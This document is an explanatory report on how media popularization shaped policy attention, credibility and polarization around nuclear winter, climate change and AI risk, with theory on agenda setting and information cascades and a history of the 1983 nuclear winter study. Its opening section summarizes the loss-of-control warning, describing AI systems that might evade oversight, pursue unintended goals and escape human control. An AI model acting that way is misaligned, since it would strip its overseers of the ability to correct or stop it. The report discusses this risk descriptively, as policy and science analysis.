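# Mass media popularization and policy attention to AI risk, compared with nuclear winter and climate change

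## The three warnings and the three effects in question

Since the early 1980s, scientists and writers have brought three warnings of global catastrophe from the technical literature to the public. Nuclear winter came first, in 1983, the year the journal *Science* published the paper known by its authors' initials, TTAPS (the S stands for the astronomer Carl Sagan). Climate change became major news in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified before the Senate. The warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control has had a wide audience since about 2014, through bestselling books and later through podcasts. Popularization means bringing a technical claim to a general audience through newspapers, books, films, podcasts or online video.

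A scientist who goes public usually hopes that lawmakers will act. She may also fear that colleagues will stop trusting her, or that the subject will become partisan. These hopes and fears concern three separate effects of popularization: those on the policy agenda, credibility and polarization.

### The warnings

The nuclear winter warning is that cities burning after a nuclear war would send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where no rain washes it out and it can stay for years. The soot would block sunlight and cool the surface, and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, estimate that famine could threaten one to two billion people after the smaller wars they consider, and most of the world's population after a war between the United States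 and Russia. However, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, found uncertainty at every step leading to such a famine, with some of the largest gaps in how a modern city would burn and how much soot it would give off. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided.

The climate warning is about heating, whereas nuclear winter would cool the planet. Carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases let sunlight in and slow the escape of heat, so the planet warms as people burn coal, oil and gas. The *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* (Lee, Calvin and colleagues), a summary for the UN's climate science panel, calls the human cause of global warming unequivocal. It puts the temperature of 2011 to 2020 at 1.1 °C above that of 1850 to 1900, and attributes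 many harms to the warming, including deaths from extreme heat and losses of food and water security. The average for January to September 2026 was higher, at about 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial level, according to the World Meteorological Organization's press release *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase "off the charts"* (2026).

The AI warning is that systems more capable than people may act against human wishes, and that people may be unable to stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it: the systems must have the necessary abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans; they must tend to use those abilities harmfully; and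 people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. The tendency could come from a malicious instruction, or from training that leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend. The strongest version of the warning is extinction risk from AI, the claim that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. It usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

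Definitions of the AI danger also vary in breadth. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition does not require that control be nearly impossible to regain. Counts of articles or hearings about "AI risk" will therefore depend on which definition the researcher uses.

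The public can check the three warnings to very different degrees. Thermometers record global warming year by year. No one has fought the kind of war that could cause a nuclear winter, so that warning rests on computer models and comparisons with other fires. The National Academies caution that past city fires may be poor guides because building materials and city layouts have changed. For severe loss of control over AI, the evidence consists of tests on existing systems and arguments about what later ones will do. Bengio and colleagues judge this evidence insufficient to settle whether today's behavior would scale up to the feared outcome. These differences complicate any comparison of the three cases, because if one group of scientists kept the public's trust and another lost it, the state of the evidence might explain the contrast regardless of newspaper coverage.

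### Credibility, polarization and the policy agenda

Credibility is how far an audience trusts the person or field giving the warning. The audience may be the public, lawmakers or fellow scientists, and a scientist can gain credibility with one while losing it with another. Pollsters measure public trust by asking people directly. Experimenters show people a statement by a scientist, vary its wording or author, and ask for ratings of honesty and competence. Signs of credibility among lawmakers include invitations to testify and advise. To assess credibility among colleagues, a researcher can look at citations, published rebuttals, prizes and elections to scientific academies, though each also depends on things other than trust. Credibility is separate from belief in the warning, since a reader may think a scientist honest and competent and still judge the forecast wrong.

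Polarization is a widening gap between the views of opposed political groups on the same question. Measuring it takes at least two polls with the same wording, some time apart. If 50 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans call a danger serious in one year, and 75 and 65 percent do ten years later, both parties have moved a long way but have not polarized, because the gap is still ten points. If the later figures were 75 and 35, the gap would have grown to forty points. The result also depends on the question, since the parties may agree that a danger exists while drifting apart on whether the government should regulate it.

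The policy agenda is the short list of problems that lawmakers and officials are actively working on at a given time. Researchers track it by counting hearings, bills, speeches, executive orders and budget lines. Being on the agenda does not guarantee legislation, since a legislature can hold hearings on a problem for years and pass nothing. A hearing on AI may concern jobs, fraud or children's use of chatbots, so counting all AI hearings together would overstate how much attention lawmakers gave to extinction risk.

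Scholars also refer to a public agenda, the problems that ordinary people consider most important. Cavari and Freedman study it in the United States and Israel using a survey question about the most important problem. Agenda setting is the effect of media coverage on which issues people consider important, regardless of their opinions on those issues. It may change the public agenda without changing the policy agenda, and lawmakers sometimes take up a problem that few voters are thinking about.

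### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, and salience is how important they think it is compared with other issues.

Joan, an invented voter, rents her apartment. When a pollster asks how worried she is that AI could escape human control, she answers "very worried". When the pollster then asks what the most important problem facing the country is, she says the cost of housing. She will vote on housing too, and a candidate who promises to do something about AI but nothing about rents will not get her vote. She is very concerned about AI, but the issue has low salience for her. A newspaper that reported only her first answer would mislead readers about what she wants from her representative.

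The question about the most important problem is the usual measure of salience, and it has a known defect. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that it mixes up two things: how much an issue matters to a person, and how far conditions or policy fall short of what the person wants. In his model each voter gives every issue a weight, and the weights add up to one. The degree to which an issue is a problem is the distance between what the voter wants and what she gets. In the simplest form of the model, the two multiply:

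score of an issue = weight × distance

The voter names the issue with the highest score. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Joan cares about three issues, and her rent falls sharply from one year to the next while nothing else changes.

| Issue | Weight | Distance, year 1 | Score, year 1 | Distance, year 2 | Score, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
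| AI | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |

In the second year Joan names AI as the country's most important problem. She is as worried about it as before and considers it just as important, and no article or podcast changed her mind. An analyst who saw only the rise in such answers could easily credit it to a book on AI published that spring.

The same thing happens in reverse. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the example of an economic crisis or a pandemic that takes immigration off voters' minds for a while, even though nothing has eased their worries about it. Rewording the question does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, tried asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". Survey answers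 about priorities are still useful, but a change in them is weak evidence that people have changed their minds about the issue itself.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose newspaper coverage of a danger doubles in a year, and congressional hearings on it double too. The coverage may have pushed lawmakers to act. The hearings may instead have come first and given reporters something to write about, which is reverse causation. Or a common cause, such as a drought, a war scare or the release of a powerful new AI system, may have set off both, and the coverage may have added nothing. These explanations can be hard to separate. Hansen's testimony, for example, was a congressional hearing, a news story and an event of an unusually hot summer all at once. The order of events is not enough to identify the cause, because reporters often write about a bill or a summit in the weeks before it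 happens, so coverage can come before a political decision without having caused it.

Organized campaigns make the problem worse. An advocacy group may pay for a documentary, publish an open letter and send lobbyists to the capital in the same month. If a law follows, the lobbying may have caused it rather than the documentary or the letter. Industries that stand to lose from regulation may run opposing campaigns, and they have the most reason to do so when coverage peaks.

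The main rival explanation for polarization is the elite cue, a signal from a politician or other prominent figure about what position supporters should take. News stories carry such cues alongside the science, so a voter may read in the same story that scientists have issued a warning and that her party's leader has dismissed it. If she then doubts the warning, researchers cannot determine from a poll whether the scientists' manner put her off or she followed her leader.

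Selection makes it hard to measure how publicity affects scientists' credibility. Reporters seek out scientists who already have high standing, and some scientists turn to the press because their colleagues would not listen. Scientists who popularize therefore differ from those who don't even before their first interview, and a simple comparison of their reputations will mix these differences with the effect of publicity.

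Claims about influence on policy often overlook these difficulties. Robock and colleagues write that the nuclear winter findings helped motivate Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the arms race and to declare in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. The findings came out two years before the declaration, which is consistent with this account but also with explanations based on the cost of the arms race, the change of leadership in Moscow or the mass protests against nuclear weapons. Even if the science did influence the two leaders, they could have learned of it from their advisers rather than through its popularization.

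The most reliable way to test whether news coverage causes an effect would be to choose at random who sees which news. The political scientist Gary King explains that researchers can seldom do this because they do not control what outlets publish, and outlets compete for readers, so coverage partly follows what the audience already cares about. King (2018), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, lists some natural experiments that researchers can use instead, in which real events expose some people and not others to something almost at random. When a new television tower goes up, for example, researchers can compare households that get no signal because they lie behind a hill with neighbors who do get one. Similarly, the cable channel Fox News reached some American towns earlier than others. Such exposure may not be fully random, because the households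 behind the hill may also be poorer or more rural, and a cable company may choose its first towns for reasons connected with their politics. In a rare exception, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded a group of mostly small news outlets to publish certain stories in one of two weeks, chosen at random.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method gets around all of these problems, and each answers a somewhat different question.

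- Theory can set out the steps by which coverage might change opinion or policy, but it cannot show that those steps took place in a particular case.
- Historical records such as memos, letters and transcripts can show who knew of a warning and what reasons they gave for acting, but not what they would have done without it.
- Counts of coverage can show when attention to a danger rose and fell, but not whether readers noticed or believed what they read.
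- Randomized experiments can show that a message changed the views of the people who saw it, but not that the change would last or would survive competing messages outside the study.
- Before-and-after studies can show that opinion shifted around the date of a film or a speech, but they cannot rule out other events of the same days.
- Natural experiments can come close to isolating the effect of exposure, but only for the places and people involved, and only if the exposure really was close to random.
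- Polls can show how concern, priorities and party gaps change over time, but not why they change.
- The record of hearings, bills and laws can show what lawmakers did and when, but it cannot show by itself what moved them to do it.

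## Theories of how public attention reaches policy

News coverage of a danger can change how urgent people think it is, whether they believe in it, and which political side they associate with it. Scholars have separate theories of these changes and of how public opinion leads to law. The main theories date from 1972 to 1999 and mostly concerned subjects such as election campaigns, poverty programs and toxic waste. Researchers can test each one against the records of nuclear winter, climate change and AI.

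### Attention

Research on agenda setting began with the 1968 US presidential campaign. In *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) argued that readers judge how much an issue matters from the amount of information in a story and its position. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs lists signals such as a lead story on page one, a large headline or the opening item of a television newscast. So if AI is on the front page for a month, readers infer that it matters, even if no editor calls it urgent, and more of them name it when pollsters ask about the country's most important problem. Lawmakers who follow the polls may then take it up, though the original theory covered only the public.

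Researchers later extended the theory to an issue's attributes, the aspects that reporters emphasize, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe. By this reasoning, a year of front-page stories about layoffs could make AI salient as a jobs problem without making extinction risk more salient. If the theory is right, the share of people who name AI as a top problem should rise soon after coverage does, even if they are no more worried than before. The AI problem they have in mind should also be the one in the headlines.

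The economist Anthony Downs expected such attention to fade. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, some experts or interest groups are alarmed but the public is not, although conditions are usually worse than they will be when the public notices.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, brings alarmed discovery, along with a cheerful confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
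3. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by the millions who benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about a threat, and by then some other problem is usually being discovered.
5. In the post-problem stage, attention is low, with occasional revivals, but the offices and programs that the government founded at the peak usually survive.

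Downs's example of a survivor was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running programs after poverty had faded as a public issue.

Downs did not think every problem goes through the issue-attention cycle. The problems likely to do so hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Climate change meets the second condition, since so many people rely on fossil fuels. Nuclear winter and the loss of control over AI fit the cycle less well, because no one suffers from them until they happen, and then nearly everyone might. New AI systems also keep giving reporters something new to write about, so the public may be slow to lose interest.

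*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the reorganization of government bodies and found that reorganization peaked at the same time as concern or immediately afterward. This supports Downs's account of institutions, although later critics objected that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. The cycle would appear in counts of coverage as a sharp rise and a slower fall while the danger remained. New agencies should be created around the peak and outlast it.

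Downs's account does not explain why some bursts of attention lead to laws and others do not. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed this question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked mainly on federal health and transportation policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize his answer as three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often before anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. The streams run largely independently, but occasionally they come together in a policy window, a short period when an advocate can attach a finished proposal to a problem that officials want to solve.

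Suppose a documentary makes loss of control over AI a major topic in Washington in March. A licensing bill may pass by summer if a senator has already drafted it and the committee chair wants one, but if experts start drafting only in March, the window for passing one may close before they finish. The Commons Library, an online collection of guides for campaigners, lists several reasons such windows close: the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

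If Kingdon is right, popularization mainly affects the problem stream and the national mood, and it cannot supply a workable bill. Similar surges of coverage should then have very different results, depending on whether a proposal and willing officials were already in place. Researchers need to check whether they were in place using records made before the outcome, because once a law has passed, almost any history is easy to describe as three streams meeting.

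Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), looked at change over longer periods. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, starts from the observation that policy usually changes little but occasionally departs sharply from the past (True, Jones and Baumgartner, *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, 2006). During stable periods, a small community of officials, legislators and interest groups handles an issue in one place, such as an agency or committee. It keeps control as long as outsiders accept its policy image, the prevailing understanding of what the issue is about. For example, US officials once treated pesticides as a means of growing more food and ignored their effects on the environment. When a rival image gains ground, other committees, agencies and courts get involved. Their involvement attracts more attention, which draws in others, and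 a policy that withstood decades of criticism can change within a few years.

Under this theory, year-to-year changes in budgets and laws should therefore be mostly tiny, with a few very large ones, rather than proportional to media coverage. The large changes should come when an issue acquires a new image and moves to new institutions. Several years of rising coverage without a new law would be only weak evidence against the theory, because a large change might still be about to happen. This makes the theory hard to test on a record as short as that of AI.

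### Belief

People can pay attention to a warning without believing it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) use the idea of an availability cascade to explain how whole communities come to fear something when hardly anyone in them has examined the evidence. In a cascade, repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Kuran and Sunstein contrast industrial waste dumps, which frightened Americans and got heavy news coverage, with deer, which got little coverage although collisions with them killed 100 people in the United States in 1996.

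Two motives drive the cascade. Some people lack information and adopt what others seem to believe, reasoning that so many people can hardly be wrong. Others want approval, so they hide their doubts or claim a fear they do not feel. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting and finds neighbors who agree. As the alarm spreads, she meets fewer of them and reads fewer articles cautioning against alarm. She starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and she risks more disapproval if she says what she thinks. Once she gives in, the remaining doubters have even fewer people who agree with them.

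Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who start cascades deliberately. In one common pattern, an interest group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Journalists spread the message, citizens write and call, and eventually the government adopts a law or regulation. The hearings help produce the coverage, so this is a case of reverse causation, running from policy attention to media attention.

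Kuran and Sunstein worried mostly about exaggerated scares, but they did not think that cascades are always harmful. Suppose, they write, that global warming is a serious problem but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. Those who believe it will then keep quiet, which hides how many of them there are. A campaigner who breaks the silence may do a public service even if she is manipulative. A cascade can also lead most people to dismiss a grave risk.

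In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticized Sunstein's work on risk for treating popular fears too much as mistakes. In their view, people's judgments of risk also express their cultural values, and leaving decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis hides disagreement about those values. If they are right, groups with different values should draw different conclusions from the same coverage. Kuran and Sunstein can explain some of these differences, since they allow for local cascades in communities whose members talk mainly to one another.

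The part of their theory about approval is easier to test. If people profess beliefs to please others, they should answer differently when no one can identify them. Researchers could compare what computer scientists say about AI in anonymous surveys with what they say under their own names. A large gap in either direction would be evidence of social pressure.

### A worked example of a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show that a crowd can settle on the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons well and no one cares about approval.

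Suppose a warning is true, but people start out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which points the right way 70 percent of the time. They decide one after another whether to accept the warning, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who still thinks the warning equally likely to be true or false tosses a coin.

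Ann decides first, so she has only her own evidence to follow. Ben can infer her evidence from her decision. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The table shows the probability of each result.

| Ann's evidence | Ben's evidence | Probability | Both accept | Both reject | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
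| Right | Wrong | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

If Ann and Ben both accepted the warning, Carla, who decides next, accepts it too, even if her own evidence points against it. Their two acceptances are about 3.1 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false (0.595 against 0.195), which outweighs her evidence, which is only about 2.3 times as likely if the warning is false as if it is true (0.7 against 0.3). Dan, who follows her, knows that she would have accepted either way, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was and accepts too, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Ben had both rejected the warning, everyone after them would have rejected it for the same reason.

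If Ann and Ben split, their decisions cancel out and Carla starts afresh, as if she were first. A split has a probability of 0.21 each time, so the chance that ten people pass without a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04 percent. Since the odds are the same after every restart, the chance that the crowd ends up wrong is the share of wrong pairs among the pairs that agree:

0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.195 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.25

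The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer about 25 percent of the time. One person relying on her own evidence would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so a crowd of thousands does only slightly better than a single member. If they had all shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

The warning in this example was true, and about three times in four the cascade leads everyone to believe it. In the remaining cases the crowd ignores a real danger. If the warning had been false, about three crowds in four would have dismissed it and the rest would have believed it. A cascade can therefore amplify a true warning as well as a false one, and people who copied each other are not necessarily mistaken.

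If Ann's evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, and the others know it, Ben and everyone after him copy her, whatever their own evidence shows. The crowd is then exactly as reliable as Ann. By the same logic, a respected scientist who speaks early could settle a question for a large public, rightly or wrongly.

Such a consensus is fragile, however, because it rests on the evidence of the first few people, no matter how many have joined since. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public report can be enough to break it, even if the report is slightly less reliable than one person's private evidence. In one version of the model, private evidence is right 75 percent of the time and the crowd reaches the correct answer with probability 0.81. An average of ten public reports per thousand decisions raises that probability to 0.98.

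The model is a deliberate simplification, since people also explain their reasons to one another, but it suggests a way to distinguish the two motives for joining a cascade. A single well-publicized report should be able to change many minds quickly if people believe a warning mainly because others seem to, but it should have much less effect if they profess belief for fear of disapproval.

### Division

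Local cascades could leave two communities with opposite beliefs, but they do not explain why beliefs would divide along party lines. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that citizens face more issues than they can study, so many adopt the positions of political figures they trust, usually their party's leaders. In his theory, called Receive-Accept-Sample, people who follow politics closely receive more messages about it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, people tend to resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. They seldom have a fixed opinion ready when a pollster calls, so they answer from whatever considerations come to mind most easily.

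If the leaders of both American parties warn that AI could escape human control, attentive voters in both parties should be the most convinced, because they hear the warning most often and have no partisan reason to resist it. If the leaders of one party then begin to call the warning a hoax, attentive supporters of that party will hear and accept the new message, while inattentive ones will hardly notice it. The gap between the parties should therefore be widest among the most attentive voters.

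Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, found a similar pattern in a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. The two questions have no obvious logical connection, and party cues would explain the link. Zaller acknowledged, though, that well-informed people might have reached both positions by reasoning from their own values, and that a single survey cannot rule this out.

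Zaller also revised some of the claims in his 1992 book. He had given science-minded elites a leading role in starting new party policies, but he now thought interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians mattered more. He had also underestimated how often politicians follow opinions that voters have not yet expressed. John F. Kennedy, for example, believed voters would turn him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls showed no public commitment to defending it. Zaller also accepted the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans copy their leaders' positions on issues but give those positions little weight when they vote.

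If the revised account is correct, polarization depends less on a scientist's tone than on whether an organized group with a stake in the issue has allied itself with a party. The gap in opinion between the parties' supporters should grow after party leaders diverge, whether or not coverage of the science has increased. Climate change is a better test of this than AI because pollsters have asked about it for decades.

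### Scientists who go to the public

The theories above mostly take the scientific claim as given and describe what happens when it reaches the public. Stephen Hilgartner and Massimiano Bucchi, who study science as a social activity, examined how popularization affects science itself.

Hilgartner (1990), in *The dominant view of popularization*, criticized the common view that scientists first produce genuine knowledge and popularizers then pass on a simplified version. On that view, any difference between the two versions is a distortion. Hilgartner argued that there is no clear line between science and popularization, since scientists also simplify when they write a review article, lecture to another department or apply for a grant. The common view is still useful to scientists, because it lets them simplify when it suits them and dismiss an unwelcome account as mere popularization.

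Some simplifications are still worse than others. A headline that leaves out a large margin of error is misleading no matter who wrote it. But when a scientist complains that a colleague has popularized their work, the real objection may be to the evidence, the choice of outlet or the colleague's politics. If Hilgartner is right, scientists will probably criticize a rival's magazine article as popularization while tolerating equally simplified articles that support their own position.

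In routine popularization, an idea moves from specialists to neighboring fields, then into textbooks and finally to the public. In *When Scientists Turn to the Public*, Bucchi (1996) contrasts this with "deviation," where scientists take a question to the public while experts are still arguing about it. The boundaries of a field, or who counts as an expert in it, may then be in dispute, and scientists can use public debate to redraw them. Bucchi adds in *Science and the media* (1998) that scientists do not turn to the public simply to correct journalists' errors or to satisfy curiosity.

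Deviation adds to the selection problem in studies of scientists' reputations, since those who go public may already have had low standing among their colleagues. Bucchi's account also implies that direct appeals to the public should be most common while experts disagree about a question, or about who is competent to answer it, and should become rarer once the field has settled.

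## The historical record on nuclear winter

The scientists who discovered nuclear winter told the public about it almost eight weeks before their colleagues could read the paper in *Science*. Bucchi calls this "deviation." Going public made nuclear winter famous and drew criticism of Sagan, but people still disagree about whether it changed nuclear policy.

### From *Ambio* to *Foreign Affairs*

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a study in the environmental journal *Ambio* of what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. They concluded that smoke from the fires would dim the sun for months. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at a research company in Los Angeles, realized that temperatures could then plunge. He worked out the effect with Sagan and three NASA scientists, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear Winter*,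 an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, that some of them had already studied a similar effect on Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a global dust storm was absorbing sunlight high in the atmosphere, and the ground was much colder than usual.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the director of the NASA center that employed Toon, Ackerman and Pollack was terrified of antagonizing the Reagan administration, and dropped his objections to the work only after Sagan stepped in. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, writes that Sagan contributed little of the science himself. The group needed his fame to get through the controversy it expected.

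From April 22 to 26, 1983, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the results. That month, the organizers of a public conference planned for the fall hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli. Howard Maccabee, a physician with a doctorate in nuclear engineering and radiation biophysics, described the campaign in *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The campaign cost $100,000, and the firm tried to place the story in *Parade* and on Phil Donahue's television talk show. The firm's chairman said the US invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, had turned out to help. The military restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters came home with little to write about.

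Sagan's article appeared in *Parade* on October 30. The conference opened in Washington the next day, and about 600 people attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. At the conference, the national coordinator of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign said that no one could dismiss the study as the rhetoric of antinuclear activists. On December 23, *Science* published the TTAPS paper, *Nuclear winter*, alongside a paper on the biological consequences by Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and others. Sagan also wrote a long policy essay for the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal read by diplomats and officials.

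Maccabee argued that publicity before publication was more typical of stock-market manipulation or hidden political aims than of honest inquiry. The researchers could answer that dozens of specialists had reviewed the work in April and that *Science* had accepted it. Still, in November neither a reader of *Parade* nor a physicist asked for a second opinion could have looked up the calculations.

Estimates of the audience for Sagan's *Parade* article range from 10 million to 50 million, though none of them shows how many people read it. Smithsonian magazine reports that more than 10 million Americans received *Parade*, and NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* reports that the article reached 10 million, but neither explains its figure. The most likely reason for the wide range is that some writers count copies and others count readers. *Parade* came inside Sunday newspapers,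 which whole households share, so 20 million copies with two and a half readers each would make an audience of 50 million.

### What *Parade* kept and what it dropped

The TTAPS study modeled several dozen hypothetical wars. Its baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of that explosive power used on cities and industry. One megaton equals the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. In *Parade*, Sagan described the baseline and a second case, in which 100 megatons exploded over cities. His *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), set out five cases with their assumptions.

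| | *Parade* | *Science* | *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold on land | −25 °C in the 5,000-megaton war | −15 to −25 °C in many wars of several thousand megatons | A fall of about 40 °C, or 30 °C if winds moderate it |
| Limits of the model | A general warning that the effects might be milder | Results "necessarily imprecise"; model covers one dimension | Same limit, with a rough estimate of the error |
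| Human extinction | "a real possibility" | "cannot be excluded," in the biology paper | Quotes the biology paper |

The temperature in *Parade* was close to the paper's baseline figure, which Maccabee gives as −23 °C after three weeks. However, *Parade* reported only the cold end of the range in the paper's abstract and omitted the milder cases. In one of these, 3,000 megatons fell on military targets alone and were assumed to raise dust but start no fires.

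The extinction claim changed more. The TTAPS paper warned of a serious threat to human survivors and other species, while the claim about extinction came from the biologists. According to Maccabee, the biologists had based their projections on a much harsher war of 10,000 megatons, with unfavorable assumptions about the smoke. In *Parade*, Sagan described the 5,000-megaton war and then reported the biologists' fears as a response to "the nuclear winter that these calculations describe." A reader would naturally assume that the 5,000-megaton war might kill everyone.

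Sagan cautioned *Parade* readers that nobody can test a nuclear war by experiment and that he and his colleagues might have missed something that would make the effects more modest. He thought it more likely, though, that they had missed something that would make the effects worse. He also wrote that more than 100 scientists had scrutinized the results and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute, but the debate over the next three years proved the latter claim wrong.

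The most surprising result in *Parade* was that the 100-megaton war would be almost as cold and dark as one fifty times larger. The notes to the *Foreign Affairs* essay help to explain this. In both cases Sagan assumed that each square kilometer of inner city burned 100,000 tonnes of material. In the baseline, 1.1 percent of that rose as smoke:

100,000 × 0.011 = 1,100 tonnes per square kilometer

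For the small war he assumed 3.3 percent:

100,000 × 0.033 = 3,300 tonnes per square kilometer

Each burning city center produced three times as much smoke in the small war as in the large one. Maccabee noted that the small war also involved about half as many explosions over cities, rather than a fiftieth as many. The result depended much more on smoke from cities than on total megatonnage. *Parade* told readers that the 100 megatons fell on cities, but not that the smoke assumptions differed.

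### The argument over the model

The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, tracking light, heat and particles up and down a single column of air. As Physics Today explained in 1985, the group assumed that smoke and dust spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The model therefore left out winds that could carry smoke away, gaps in the cloud, and the warm ocean beside the freezing land.

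These simplifications matter because the share of sunlight that gets through smoke falls exponentially as the smoke thickens. If scattering is ignored and the sun is directly overhead, then

share of sunlight reaching the ground = e^(−d)

where d, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. The table starts from an optical depth of three, a value that climate modelers used in 1984.

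| Smoke | Optical depth | Sunlight reaching the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Full amount | 3 | 5% |
| One third | 1 | 37% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A tenfold error in the smoke would thus be the difference between near darkness and haze. Maccabee says that the Defense Nuclear Agency and some weapons experts thought TTAPS had overestimated the smoke by about that much. Gaps in the smoke matter for the same reason. If all the smoke in the first row drifted over half the hemisphere, the depth there would double to six and almost no light would reach the ground, but the other half would have full sun. On average, the ground would get 50 percent of normal sunlight instead of 5.

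Russell Seitz, a physicist and one of the most persistent critics, objected that the authors had modeled the Earth as a smooth, dry ball with no oceans, winds or nights. In *The Wall Street Journal* in November 1986, he wrote that nuclear winter was melting. He did not reject climate models as such, as Marsh (2019) points out in *Life cycle of a star*, and he spoke well of the more sophisticated ones. He complained that scientists had presented a crude first estimate to the world as a finding, and the comparison with *Parade* supports him on this.

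In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan had admitted the main weakness. He wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, which would still leave a catastrophe, and that he would ignore the correction to provide a "margin of safety." He also wrote that the darkness might last longer than the model showed, because sunlight would heat the smoke, and the warm layer above cold air would suppress the vertical mixing that normally brings particles down. Building a margin of safety into a forecast makes it less accurate, and critics could fairly call the result a worst case.

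Both sides cited the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia. Sagan stressed that a cooling of only about 1 °C brought the "year without a summer." Maccabee replied that Tambora had put roughly as many tons of particles into the stratosphere as the baseline war would, without causing a worldwide disaster. The comparison is weaker than it looks because volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, while soot absorbs it, as Maccabee explained elsewhere in his article.

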